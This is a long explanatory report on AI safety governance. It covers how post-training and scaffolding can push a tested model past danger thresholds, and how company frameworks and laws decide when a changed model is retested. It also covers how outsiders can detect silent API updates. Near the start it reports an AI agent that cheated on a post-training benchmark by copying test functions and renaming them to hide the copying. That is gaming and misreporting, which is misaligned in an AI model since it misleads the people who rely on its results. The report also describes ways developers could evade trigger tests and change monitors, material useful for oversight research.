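Sonnet 4.5 came out in September 2025, so the best result went from closing 6% of the gap to closing 72% in little more than a year. The comparison doesn't include Claude Opus 5 or GPT-6 Astra, and stronger agents may already do better.

The first part of this rise was the easiest. Base models often fail because they give their answers in the wrong format, and including a few solved examples in the prompt raises the average to 18.1. Rank and colleagues expected that agents could reach about 30 mainly by teaching models to follow instructions and format answers. They thought that approaching 50 would probably require reinforcement learning, distillation or new methods. The latest agents are in that harder range, but their progress is uneven.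 With TrainExplorer, the models average 11.4% on competition mathematics, compared with 29.2% for the official versions, but 92% on using software tools, compared with 85% for the official versions.

Cheating could inflate some results. The judge flagged Opus 4.6 for contaminated training data in 12 of its 84 runs, and such a judge can miss cases. In one run, the agent had renamed functions copied from the test, which made the copying harder to spot.

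Epoch AI, which charts the results, says that the combined score reflects broad post-training competence. That describes the agents fairly, but each model they train is trained for only one test and may be worse at everything else. This would be a serious limitation for companies that want a good general assistant, but not for someone who wants a single dangerous skill. Even in the first round of tests, an agent raised Gemma-3-4B's score on tool use to 89%, compared with 67% for Google's own version.

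The benchmark doesn't show that agents could add as much to a frontier model, which is far larger and has already had extensive post-training. But it gives reason to doubt that gains come at a steady yearly rate, because each new model can be a better post-trainer than the last and its users can run many copies at once. Results also depend on the software around the agent. GLM-5.2 scored 31.7 in an ordinary coding framework and 39.0 in TrainExplorer, which gives the agent a library of more than 300 research papers and has it change one part of the training at a time. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) generates post-training tasks for models to practice on, so that developers can train the skill into the model itself.

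If agents doubled the rate of improvement, from tenfold a year to tenfold every six months, the margin in the worked example would last between four and five months instead of nine.

### How wide a margin would have to be

A safety margin has to cover both the growth expected before the next test and any post-training gain on top of it, and the two multiply. With Anthropic's 4x interval and a 5x post-training gain, the margin would have to be 20x. In the worked example, this equals 35 points, so the test would have to trigger at 25% instead of 40%. With a 20x gain, the margin would be 80x and the trigger would fall to about 9%.

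A trigger at 9% would catch many models that pose little danger, and on a multiple-choice test a model could reach it by guessing. The developer would have to adopt strong safeguards long before it needed them, or would face pressure to raise the trigger. A narrower margin is easier to defend if the developer tests more often, or if its own fine-tuning has already brought out much of the likely gain. When a developer tries to imitate a well-funded attacker, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, the measured score can include some of the gain that would otherwise have to be forecast, but not gains from techniques that nobody has invented yet.

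Any such calculation needs a clearly defined danger line, and few companies provide one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the published safety policies of twelve AI companies for SaferAI on 65 criteria, many adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%.

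The researchers say that thresholds should include safety margins because dangerous capabilities could arise unexpectedly. They treat this as part of risk analysis and evaluation, where the median score was 17%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion in that area would still score only 39%, the lowest such figure among the four areas assessed. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it will accept, and many thresholds use unmeasurable terms such as "severe". The grades cover written commitments, so a company may do more or less in practice than its policy promises.

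### Claims that a model is unable to cause harm

A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. Stelling and colleagues describe three arguments that developers of frontier models typically use. An inability argument holds that the model lacks the dangerous capability, a control argument that safeguards would prevent harm even if the model had it, and an alignment argument that the model is unlikely to attempt harm. Later enhancements are a particular problem for safety cases that rely on the inability argument.

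An inability argument is attractive because it doesn't depend on safeguards that someone might get around. But its conclusion has to hold for as long as people use the model, and the evidence comes from testing only one checkpoint. The developer must therefore also forecast that no later training, tool or scaffolding will add more capability than the margin allows, and this forecast is subject to all the errors of the methods above. New techniques can also weaken a control argument, but the developer can respond by improving its filters and monitoring.

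The developer can make an inability claim easier to support by attaching conditions. It might claim only that nobody spending less than $1 million could bring the model to the danger line within the next six months. That may be enough for a model on the company's own servers, because the company can test again or add safeguards when the period ends. Once the weights are public, the argument has to hold against whatever techniques people develop for as long as copies exist.

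## When should a changed model be tested again?

An argument that a model is too weak to cause serious harm needs new evidence whenever the model changes. Company policies and laws therefore set conditions for testing a model again, but most of these conditions cover only a "significant", "material" or "substantial" change. The developer often has to judge whether a change qualifies before running the tests that would show it.

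### An invented update

Suppose a company spends $200 million on computing power to train a coding model. In safety tests at release, the model completes 12% of a set of 20-step hacking exercises. The company would treat it as dangerous if it completed half of them.

Three months later, the company spends $1 million on reinforcement learning with 1,500 hard synthetic tasks, in which the model has to find and fix bugs in large programs. Xiaomi's runs for MiMo-V2.6 were about this size. The company keeps the product's name and isn't trying to teach the model to hack.

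| | At release | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Coding benchmark | 70% | 74% |
| Reliability on each step of a hacking exercise | 90% | 97% |
| Hacking exercises completed | 12% | 54% |

The company runs the coding benchmark on every version but runs the hacking exercises only in full assessments. It sees a 4-point gain in coding and doesn't know that the model has crossed the threshold for dangerous hacking ability.

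### OpenAI: suspicion comes before testing

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold, unless an existing report on safeguards already deals with the risks at that level. OpenAI gives four examples:

- every frontier model that it plans to release
- any agent that substantially advances the frontier, including important ones that only its own staff use
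- a significant change in how people can use an existing model, such as allowing fine-tuning or publishing the weights
- incremental updates or distilled models with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability"

A footnote narrows the last example. If OpenAI distils, fine-tunes or quantises a model that it has rated below High, the result will ordinarily need no additional safety measures unless there is reason to believe that capability has risen significantly. (Quantising means storing the weights with less numerical precision, which makes a model cheaper to run.)

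This rule is circular. OpenAI has to run automated tests before deployment only on covered models. These tests could reveal a jump in hacking ability, but whether an incremental update is covered depends largely on whether someone already suspects a jump. In the invented case nobody does, because a gain of 4 points on a coding benchmark is roughly what the team was hoping for.

The general rule covers more than the examples, which helps a little. Under it, staff could argue before any test that practice in repairing programs may carry over to attacking them, as Anthropic believes happened with Claude Mythos Preview. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, decides unclear cases. But someone has to refer the case to the group, and they may think a model that last scored 12% is too far from the 50% threshold to refer.

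The footnote also treats quantisation, distillation and fine-tuning alike, though they affect capability very differently. Quantising a model rarely makes it more capable, and a distilled model usually stays weaker than the teacher that has already passed the tests. Fine-tuning can make a model more capable than the version that was tested, especially when it includes reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check. The presumption that nothing important has changed is therefore reasonable for quantised models but much weaker for fine-tuned ones.

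For a model rated High, the next threshold is Critical. In cybersecurity these levels are far apart, since a model can be rated High just for automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. An update could make a High model much better at hacking without requiring a new assessment, as long as the existing safeguards report covers the risks and Critical still seems out of reach.

In 2025, OpenAI wrote that advances in reasoning let it improve models with less training than before, so it wanted automated tests that could keep up with faster releases, along with occasional "deep dives" by experts to check those tests. The company may well run the automated tests on more versions than its rule covers.

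Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting the framework, most of which dates back to 2023, because models were approaching or reaching its critical thresholds. OpenAI also said it was applying stronger safeguards than before when it scales up post-training.

In November, OpenAI described a three-stage process: research in an isolated environment, use by employees, and release. A model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). Before release, OpenAI also checks alerts from its monitoring of employees' use for signs that the underlying model's behaviour has changed.

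Moving to a new stage is a better trigger for retesting than a suspected capability gain because people can recognize the move without estimating anything. It would prompt a review of the hypothetical update if further training returned the released model to the research stage. If the company instead treated the update as a change to a model already on the market, the model would stay in the same stage and the review might never happen.

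### Anthropic: from the calendar to judgement

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, avoided this circularity by setting in advance when tests were due. In October 2024, the company extended the interval for checking the effect of better fine-tuning and scaffolding from three months to six.

In its public record of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) explains why it lengthened the interval between tests. It had finished its latest round three days after the three-month deadline, and the extra time had allowed better elicitation. Some of its tests had also lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. Anthropic concluded that a longer interval would avoid rushed, lower-quality work. At the same time, it dropped the fixed sixfold safety margin because it could not confidently measure a model's margin with its methods.

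Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) sets out the six-month rule in its later form. Anthropic would routinely run preliminary checks and carry out a full assessment if a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to receive such an assessment. Either of two conditions was enough:

- Automated tests in risk-relevant fields showed an improvement equivalent to at least four times the effective compute.
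- Six months' worth of fine-tuning and other elicitation methods had accumulated.

Anthropic measured the second condition in calendar time because it had no good way to estimate how much such improvements add. This measure is crude, but the condition takes effect even if nobody has noticed a gain. Comparing each version with the last fully assessed model also captures the total of several small gains, whereas comparing it with the previous version would capture only the latest one.

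Suppose each doubling of effective compute adds 4 points to the coding score. The invented update is then equivalent to one doubling, which does not meet the first condition unless the automated tests also include long hacking exercises. The calendar condition takes effect three months after the update, which is six months after the assessment at release. Anthropic aimed to finish an assessment within about a month, so the updated model could be in use for about four months before anyone had the results. Even then, the policy had no formal threshold for hacking. It listed cyber operations as an ability to investigate, with tests before or after deployment.

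Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8, 2026, relies much more on judgement. The company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months that covers every publicly deployed model and the evidence about its capabilities. Between reports, it publishes a separate analysis if it releases a model it considers "significantly more capable" than all the models whose relevant risks it has already analysed in public. For some internal models, which could pose much greater risks from misaligned behaviour or automated research, it must publish an analysis within 30 days of reaching that conclusion.

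A Risk Report can describe the situation as of a date up to 30 days before publication. If the company made the hypothetical update just after that date and published the next report six months after the last, the public could wait about seven months for an analysis of the updated model. Anthropic would probably know more by then, since it also tests models in development and publishes system cards with new ones, but the policy's schedule doesn't guarantee that.

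The words "than all" create another gap. If the update makes a mid-sized model as good at hacking as Anthropic's best model, the mid-sized model may not need a separate analysis, because Anthropic has already analysed a model at that level. This makes sense if both models have the same safeguards, but less sense if Anthropic offers the best model only to selected partners, as it initially did with Mythos Preview, while anyone can use the smaller one.

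Hacking is still not among the policy's four capability thresholds, which concern known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. A model that is better at hacking might also be better at sabotage, so the update could still matter under the misaligned AI threshold. Anthropic tests its models for cyber skills, but this policy doesn't set a level of hacking ability that would require stronger safeguards.

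The consequences of crossing a threshold have also changed. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* says the original policy committed Anthropic to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before the next level. The current policy separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it doesn't promise to follow alone. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace. Under the current policy, a missed trigger mainly delays an analysis and a decision by the company's leaders, whereas before it could have delayed a mandatory pause.

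The newer system allows deeper work. Anthropic says it holds Risk Reports to a higher standard of thoroughness than system cards and needs a longer interval to meet it. But Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that relevant capabilities might change suddenly as models scale up. That possibility is the best reason to keep some trigger that works faster than a report every few months.

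### Google DeepMind

The first version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, aimed for new tests after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Under the September 2025 version, the company repeats its risk assessment for later versions of a released model if they have meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance.

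The company also uses "early warning" tests whose alert threshold includes a safety margin. If that threshold were 25%, for example, the margin would not have helped with the hypothetical update. The model scored 12% in one round of tests and would have passed 50% well before the next. The company would have discovered this before the next round only if it had treated a 4-point coding gain as material and tested the model again.

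### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act places duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and an accompanying Code of Practice describes how to meet them. A company that signs the code assesses a model's risks before putting it on the market and records the results in a Model Report for the regulator. It must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for accepting the risks. If the reason is a deliberate change to the model, the company must finish reassessing the risks before it releases the change.

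OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), published in May, explains how the company complies with European and Californian law. Its first example of a reason to update a Model Report is that a model's capabilities "materially change through further post-training". The invented update fits this description, but the duty to update the report still depends on the company having grounds to believe that the change was material.

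There is also a regular check. Every six months, OpenAI decides whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It will not consider an update necessary in three situations:

- The model's capabilities have not materially changed since the last update.
- OpenAI plans to release a more capable model in less than a month.
- The model counts as similarly safe or safer under the code's criteria.

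The first exception again requires someone to have measured the capabilities. The second saves work on a model that will soon be replaced as the most capable, but customers may keep using it long after its successor arrives.

More promisingly, the code provides for lighter tests, such as automated ones, at trigger points that the company chooses. OpenAI lists an updated model's release as one possible trigger. A release is easy to recognise, so testing then could detect the gain in the invented update even if nobody suspected it, provided the light tests include long hacking exercises. However, OpenAI says only that it "may from time to time" run such tests.

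OpenAI also records foreseeable conditions under which its case for accepting a model's risks might no longer hold. Such conditions could make a vague rule much more precise. The company behind the invented model could have written at release that its case would fail if any later version completed more than 25% of the hacking exercises. It would then have had an obvious reason to run the exercises on every version.

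*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) criticises governance rules for using terms such as "material change" and "substantial modification" without tying them to clear thresholds in a model's behaviour. It points to one partial exception in the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines. Under these, someone other than the original developer who modifies a model generally becomes a provider with their own legal duties if the change uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

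Anyone can apply this rule before training begins, without testing the model for danger. But a third of $200 million is about $67 million, so an outside company could carry out the hypothetical update more than 60 times before reaching the threshold. Cursor's Composer 1.5, which took more compute to post-train than to pre-train, would easily exceed one third, but the rule misses the cheap changes that are the concern here. If the original developer makes the change, the guidelines treat it as further work on the same model, so the developer's existing duties continue.

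California's SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The law doesn't say how much modification is substantial, but it requires large developers to explain in their published frameworks how they decide. Compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning counts towards the threshold for a frontier model, but that threshold determines whether the law applies, not when a developer must test again.

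A developer could therefore define "substantially modified" by compute, by benchmark scores or by a committee's judgement. The hypothetical update would probably not meet the first definition and might not meet the second, and the committee would consider it only if someone thought it worth discussing. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, closely follows California's law, so it is likely to have the same problem.

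### Capability, drift and component triggers

Abraham and Bucknall propose replacing "material change" with three triggers, each with its own consequence. They were responding to the wider problem that outsiders can't confirm whether the deployed model is the one the company tested.

| Trigger | What sets it off | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large enough shift in benchmark scores, a significant change in refusals on a fixed set of safety tests, or a dangerous ability that was absent before | Carry out a full re-evaluation |
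| Drift | A large enough change in how the model answers a big, fixed set of prompts, for example in how reliably it follows a required format | Update the documentation |
| Component | A change to the software around the model, such as its standing instructions, filters, tools or computing allowance per answer | Disclose the change within a fixed period |

The capability trigger can remove the circularity if the developer runs the same tests on every version, whether or not anyone expects a gain. The developer must also choose which tests to include. The invented update gains 4 points and attracts no attention if the set has only short programming problems, but it gains 42 points and leads to a full assessment if the set includes the hacking exercises.

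Drift is a less useful sign of danger. OpenAI's update that made GPT-4o more flattering might well have set off this trigger without any gain in capability. The invented update could make the model more capable without setting it off, because its effects appear mainly in long programming tasks and the model's answers to thousands of everyday prompts might hardly change. Even if those answers did change, the developer would only have to update its documentation, which is a sensible response to a change in style but not to a model that has become four times as likely to complete an attack.

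The component trigger doesn't cover changes to the model's weights. Abraham and Bucknall's list includes routing between models and even the tokenizer, which splits text into pieces for the model to read. They designed this trigger for changes around the model, which existing rules tend to overlook, and they leave changes in the weights to the other two triggers. More training could therefore set off no trigger if it moved neither the benchmark scores nor the everyday answers far enough. Adding any change of weights to the list would fix this, since a developer always knows when it has deployed new weights.

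Some component changes call for retesting as well as disclosure, because new tools alone can greatly improve a model's results, as estimates by Davidson and colleagues suggest. To catch such gains, the developer would have to run the capability tests with the new tools switched on.

### Gaming the trigger tests

Abraham and Bucknall acknowledge that any fixed threshold invites Goodhart effects, in which a measure becomes less informative once people aim for it. Developers may optimise for the trigger tests while the model changes in ways the tests don't cover. Abraham and Bucknall's numerical thresholds are only illustrative, so the effect of a rule would depend heavily on details such as how it combines scores and which version of the model it uses for comparison.

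Suppose the set has ten tests and the rule requires a full re-evaluation if the average rises by 5 points. The invented update adds 42 points on hacking and 4 on coding. If the other eight scores stay level, the average rises by only 4.6 points, so the rule doesn't require a re-evaluation. A separate limit for each dangerous ability would have caught the gain in hacking.

A developer could also divide a large gain into small ones. If the rule compares each version only with the one before, five 4-point updates add 20 points without any single update reaching a 5-point limit. This can happen unintentionally, because a team that knows small updates go out faster will make more of them. Anthropic's 2025 policy avoided the problem by comparing each model with the last one that had received a full assessment.

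Refusals can also hide a capability gain. If new training makes a model better at hacking but also more likely to decline hacking requests, its test score may not change. The proposal helps by counting a significant change in refusals as a trigger for retesting, but to measure the model's hacking ability, the developer would still need to test a version that rarely refuses.

Abraham and Bucknall suggest changing the benchmarks regularly or giving qualified outsiders access to private tests, which they expect to reduce the problem but not eliminate it. Changing the benchmarks also makes scores harder to compare over time, since a higher score might only mean that the new tasks are easier. The developer can instead run the old and new versions of the model on the same new tasks, but it then has to keep the old version available and pay for twice as many runs.

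The proposal works best for models that a company runs on its own servers, where a regulator can enforce the company's duty of disclosure. Models with published weights are a harder case, which Abraham and Bucknall leave to future work.

### The case against re-testing every update

The Frontier Model Forum estimates that a single bottleneck in a full assessment can take up to two weeks. If each assessment took that long, the five major updates that OpenAI made to GPT-4o in a year would have needed ten weeks of testing. A large company could manage that, but it could not fully assess each of the many small adjustments that went into those updates.

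Frequent testing can also make the tests worse, as Anthropic found with its three-month interval. A team that is always preparing for the next round of tests has less time to improve its elicitation or develop harder tasks. It may then produce many recent scores that all underestimate the model's capabilities.

False alarms would add to the workload. Suppose a developer runs 20 independent tests on each update, and each test has a 5% chance of showing a worrying rise in capability when there has been none. About 64% of harmless updates would then set off at least one alarm (1 − 0.95²⁰). A stricter limit that cuts each test's chance of a false alarm to 1% would lower that figure to 18%, but the tests would also miss more of the smaller real gains.

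Finally, some updates are urgent. OpenAI began to withdraw the flattering version of GPT-4o three days after releasing it. Restoring an older, tested version requires no new danger tests, but a company that has to train a fix may not be able to leave the faulty model in service for two weeks while it tests the replacement.

These are good arguments against a full assessment of every update, but they are much weaker against a short automated test. OpenAI already distinguishes automated tests that can keep pace with releases from slower work by experts. In the invented case, 20 hacking exercises would be enough. If the company investigated every version that completed six or more, it would miss the updated model about 1% of the time and raise a false alarm on an unchanged model about 3% of the time.

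This calculation assumes that the results of the exercises are independent and, more importantly, that the company thought to test for hacking. The content of the training data can help a developer choose what to test. None of the triggers above refers to that content, although the developer knows before training starts whether it has added a new subject or much harder tasks. A rule could require hacking tests after any substantial new training in programming.

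Such a rule would still miss less obvious connections, like the one Ye and colleagues found between programming puzzles and mathematics. Regular full assessments are therefore needed to catch gains in abilities that neither the training data nor the short tests would lead anyone to check. The interval between full assessments limits how long such a gain can go unnoticed, provided they cover the ability.

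## How can testers tell that a model has changed, and re-test it efficiently?

A developer knows when it has deployed new weights, but everyone else may have to infer the change from the model's answers. Abraham and Bucknall define a *silent update* as a change to a deployed AI system that materially affects what users experience and isn't publicly disclosed. The developer may have changed the weights, or only the filters, standing instructions or routing around them. An update isn't silent if the developer publishes a new version number or new test results.

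### What companies disclose

Abraham and Bucknall's Silent Updates Scorecard covers nine companies that offer their own models through an *API*, an interface that lets other programs send requests to a model. The companies are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. The scorecard has 29 questions, worth up to 37 points, on topics such as version names, change logs and the link between safety tests and versions. One person scored the companies from public documents and ordinary API access, and a co-author then checked the evidence behind each score. They searched for counterexamples when every company scored zero on a question.

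The average was 16.4 points. OpenAI scored highest with 23 and Meta lowest with 8. The individual answers are more informative than the totals.

| What outsiders can find | Companies |
|---|---|
| Version names or dates in the API | 9 of 9 |
| Numerical safety results | 7 of 9 |
| A documented way to keep using one fixed version | 5 of 9 |
| A list of which version each general name currently points to | 2 of 9 |
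| A safety evaluation that names the exact version tested | 1 of 9, in part |
| A way to confirm that the model in service is the one evaluated | 0 of 9 |

Anthropic is the partial exception because it gives its models fixed identifiers and said it tested the final released version of Claude Opus 4.7, but some of the dangerous-capability scores were the highest from several internal versions. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" but doesn't link that name to the dated versions customers can request, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07. Even if the names matched, customers would have to trust that the company had labeled the model correctly.

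The model name "deepseek-chat" has been available since May 2024, and over 19 months it pointed to a succession of models across ten documented releases. A customer who never edited their program would have used several different models. DeepSeek listed the changes in its release notes, but a test result for "deepseek-chat" is still hard to interpret without a date.

The scorecard measures only what outsiders can see, so a low score doesn't prove that a company keeps poor records or hides its changes. Better disclosure is technically possible. For example, Replicate, which hosts other developers' models, identifies each deployment by a *hash*, a code calculated from its contents. An evaluator can record the hash and later check whether it has changed.

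Contracts also hinder outside checks. Six of the nine companies have terms that either restrict benchmarking or ban competing uses in language broad enough to discourage benchmarking. Abraham and Bucknall propose legal protection for researchers who test models in good faith, alongside their three triggers for disclosure and re-testing.

### The tested checkpoint and the released one

A model can also change between its evaluation and its release. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* (2025) reports that METR evaluated an earlier checkpoint of that model, with seven days of access. METR says this access began a week before the release. It ran quick experiments with scaffolding designed for another model, and its results agreed with those OpenAI shared. OpenAI then ran a final round of automated tests on the launched model, a sensible check for late changes.

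An earlier checkpoint can be stronger than the released model. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes a statement that METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 that was stronger at AI research than the released model. In that case, METR's test would tend to overestimate the released model's ability in that field.

Anthropic sometimes tests several snapshots of a model and reports the best result. For Claude Opus 5, it ran automated biology tests on multiple snapshots and on a version without safeguards, then published the highest score on each test as an estimate of the upper limit of the model's abilities. This is the cautious choice when the aim is to rule out a dangerous ability. If even the highest score is far below the threshold, uncertainty about which snapshot most resembles the released model matters less.

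However, the highest score among several snapshots is a poor baseline for measuring change. Suppose five snapshots each have a true success rate of 30%, and testers give each one 100 different tasks. Each score will have a standard error of about 4.6 points, and the highest of the five will average about 35% by chance alone. A later version with a true rate of 35%, tested once, would then seem no better than the old one. To measure a gain, testers should compare one identified version with another, or at least take the highest score from equal numbers of old and new snapshots.

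Refusals can force testers to use different versions of a model for different tests. With Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic took several biology scores from an earlier "helpful-only" snapshot because refusals had lowered the model's results, but it ran its automated tests for novel biological weapons on the final version. Even the helpful-only snapshot occasionally refused or underperformed, though Anthropic doesn't think this affected its conclusions. Readers need to know which version produced each score before they can compare it with a later score.

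### Detecting a change through an API

An outsider can look for a change without access to the weights:

1. Send a fixed set of prompts many times and record the answers.
2. Send the same prompts later, with the same settings.
3. Calculate how far apart the two sets of answers are.
4. Work out how often chance would produce a difference that large.

A single changed answer is weak evidence that a model has changed, because models usually choose their words partly at random. Even the probabilities of those words vary slightly with the hardware and with which other users' requests the computer is processing at the same time.

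*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test for changes that sends a model the letter "x" and requests a single token in reply. Some APIs also return the logarithms of the probabilities of the most likely tokens, which provide much more information than the chosen token does. The test averages these values over repeated requests before and after a possible change, then measures the gap between the averages. It then repeatedly shuffles all the measurements into two random groups. If the real gap is larger than nearly all the gaps between shuffled groups, the model has probably changed.

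Chauvin and colleagues altered five small models by fine-tuning them, deleting weights or adding random noise, and tested the method on the 290 resulting versions. They measured accuracy with the *AUC*, the chance that a changed model produces a larger gap than an unchanged one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Method | AUC | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
|---|---|---|
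| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Comparison of longer written answers | 0.670 | $146 |
| Log probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |

The margins of error for the first and third methods overlap, so the new method's clearest advantage is its cost. Its accuracy is good given that some alterations were as small as one step of fine-tuning on one example. However, only 23% of the working model endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many companies' APIs, returned the necessary probabilities. (An endpoint is one model as served by one company.)

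*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that needs only the model's answers. It uses prompts on which two possible first tokens are almost tied. With the randomness setting at its minimum, a model normally gives the same first token every time, but on these prompts it switches between the two. A tiny change to the weights can break the tie, and one of the tokens then disappears from the answers.

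To find such prompts, the researchers send many short inputs three times each and keep those that produce more than one answer. They record 50 reference answers for each chosen prompt and later collect three new ones. One prompt wouldn't be enough, because an unchanged model that picks each of two tokens half the time will give three matching answers by chance in a quarter of cases (2 × 0.5³). With five such prompts, this will happen on all of them only about once in 1,000 checks.

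With five prompts, the method reached an AUC of 0.9 on nine small models, and hourly checks cost about $2.20 a year. The researchers monitored 53 live endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. In one case, the hosting company had replaced a Mistral model with an entirely different one, according to its change log.

Neither study shows that outsiders can monitor every frontier model this way. The newer study covered only cheap endpoints, and the method failed on two where the API hid the model's reasoning, so the researchers could not see the first token.

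If a model's weights are public, an auditor can also check that a hosting company is serving that exact model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) presents a test for substituted models, including cases where the company sends only some requests to a cheaper, compressed version. This test helps establish which model is being served, whereas the tracking methods only compare an endpoint with its own earlier behavior.

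### What an alert means

A detected change isn't always a capability gain. The company may have compressed the model, edited its system prompt or moved it to different hardware. In 2025, faults in Anthropic's infrastructure made Claude's answers worse, and at their peak affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. The tracking methods can't distinguish such a fault from training that makes a model better at hacking.

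Companies don't always explain suspected changes to their models. Chauvin and colleagues applied log probability tracking to 189 endpoints over more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them to models with public weights. They had asked four companies about earlier suspected changes. Two didn't reply and two declined to give details, though one of these said it made changes regularly. The 37 changes are unconfirmed, so some could be false alarms.

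Evaluators can still use an alert to decide when to pay for capability tests. Log probability tracking could also detect training that barely changes everyday answers, as in the hypothetical update.

The absence of an alert is weaker evidence. In the 2025 tests, every method struggled to detect small amounts of LoRA fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added parameters instead of all the weights. After 256 steps, LoRA had moved one model's weights about 250 times less than ordinary fine-tuning had. A company could also recognise the monitoring prompts and send them to the old model. If it changes only the tools around the model, the first token of the model's reply to the prompt "x" may stay the same.

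### Re-testing in stages

After an alert, or whenever a developer deploys new weights, testers can start cheaply and go further only if the results justify it:

1. Run a small set of automatic tests covering each dangerous ability of concern. Keep the tools, prompts and time limits the same as for the old version.
2. If a score passes a mark chosen in advance, run a larger set of new tasks and put more effort into elicitation, including fine-tuning.
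3. If the larger test confirms the gain, bring in experts and run trials with people.

The second stage needs new tasks because a score may have passed the threshold partly by luck. Choosing the threshold in advance also makes it harder for a team to explain away an inconvenient result.

Anthropic partly followed this approach when it tested Claude Opus 5 for capabilities relevant to biological and chemical weapons. It ran only automated tests and skipped expert red-teaming and trials with people, because it judged that the model's capabilities did not exceed those of Claude Mythos 5.

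| Test | Mark for notable capability | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Planning how to acquire a virus, first task | Above 0.80 | 0.802 |
| Planning how to acquire a virus, second task | Above 0.80 | 0.872 |
| Virology questions with images | 0.221 | 0.59 |
| Designing DNA that evades screening | 10 of 10 pathogens | 7 of 10 |

Opus 5 passed three of the four thresholds, but this did not lead to deeper testing. That is defensible, since Anthropic already applied the safeguards for known biological weapons. But once a model easily passes a threshold, testers can't use that threshold to detect further gains. Opus 4.8, for example, had already scored 0.47 on the virology questions, more than twice the threshold.

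A better threshold would be relative to the last model that had the full set of tests. For example, a developer could require expert testing if a new model scored more than 0.05 above that model. Opus 5 scored 0.03 above Mythos 5 on the virology questions, so this rule would not have required expert testing, but the developer would at least have decided in advance how large a gain to accept without it.

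### How many tasks a comparison needs

Twenty tasks were enough to catch the invented update's rise in hacking success from 12% to 54%. Smaller gains need many more. Suppose the old version succeeds on 30% of tasks and the new one on 40%. The testers want an 80% chance of detecting the difference (the test's *power*), and they accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no difference (its *significance level*). If each version attempts a separate set of tasks once, the number of tasks needed per version is approximately:

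n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 come from the chosen significance level and power. The result is 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.24) ÷ 0.01, or about 350 independent tasks per version.

| Success rate of the new version | Tasks needed per version |
|---|---|
| 35% | About 1,370 |
| 40% | About 350 |
| 50% | About 90 |
| 60% | About 40 |

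With only 50 tasks per version, the testers would have about an 18% chance of detecting the rise from 30% to 40%, so they would usually report no significant change. METR had similar difficulty with GPT-4's rise from 30% to 38%.

Testers can save effort by giving both versions the same tasks. Some tasks are harder than others for both versions, so comparing results task by task removes much of the noise. To account for this in the formula, testers subtract 2r√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)] from the sum in square brackets, where r is the correlation between the two versions' results.

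| Correlation between the versions' results | Tasks needed to detect a rise from 30% to 40% |
|---|---|
| 0 | About 350 |
| 0.25 | About 265 |
| 0.5 | About 180 |
| 0.75 | About 90 |

At a correlation of 0.5, out of every 100 tasks, the new version would solve about 17 that the old one failed and fail about 7 that the old one solved. Two versions from the same base model may well have correlated results, but testers have to measure the correlation because a new round of training can change which tasks are easy for a model.

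A developer that saved the old version's result on each task doesn't need to run that version again unless the test conditions have changed. Outside testers may find that the old version is no longer available from the developer, though another company sometimes still hosts it. For example, Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its API in April 2026, while Amazon's service listed it until September. But Abraham and Bucknall found that hosts can differ in their filters and numerical precision, so some of the measured difference between versions may come from the host.

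Repeating a few tasks many times doesn't replace having more tasks. Suppose a model always solves 10 of 20 tasks and never solves the other 10. It would score exactly 50% on every repeat, which looks very precise, but it could easily score 30% or 70% on 20 different tasks of a similar kind. OpenAI acknowledges that the margins of error in its GPT-4.5 tests can be too narrow when a test has few tasks, because they reflect variation between attempts at the same task but not all the variation between tasks.

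### When the old tests are too easy

Adding more tasks won't help testers detect a difference between two versions of a model if both solve nearly all of them. In November 2026, Mowshowitz wrote that Claude Mythos 5.2 had essentially saturated ExploitBench. On ExploitGym, another test of hacking ability, the model solved 341 of 869 tasks, which leaves room to measure improvement, though not every remaining task is solvable.

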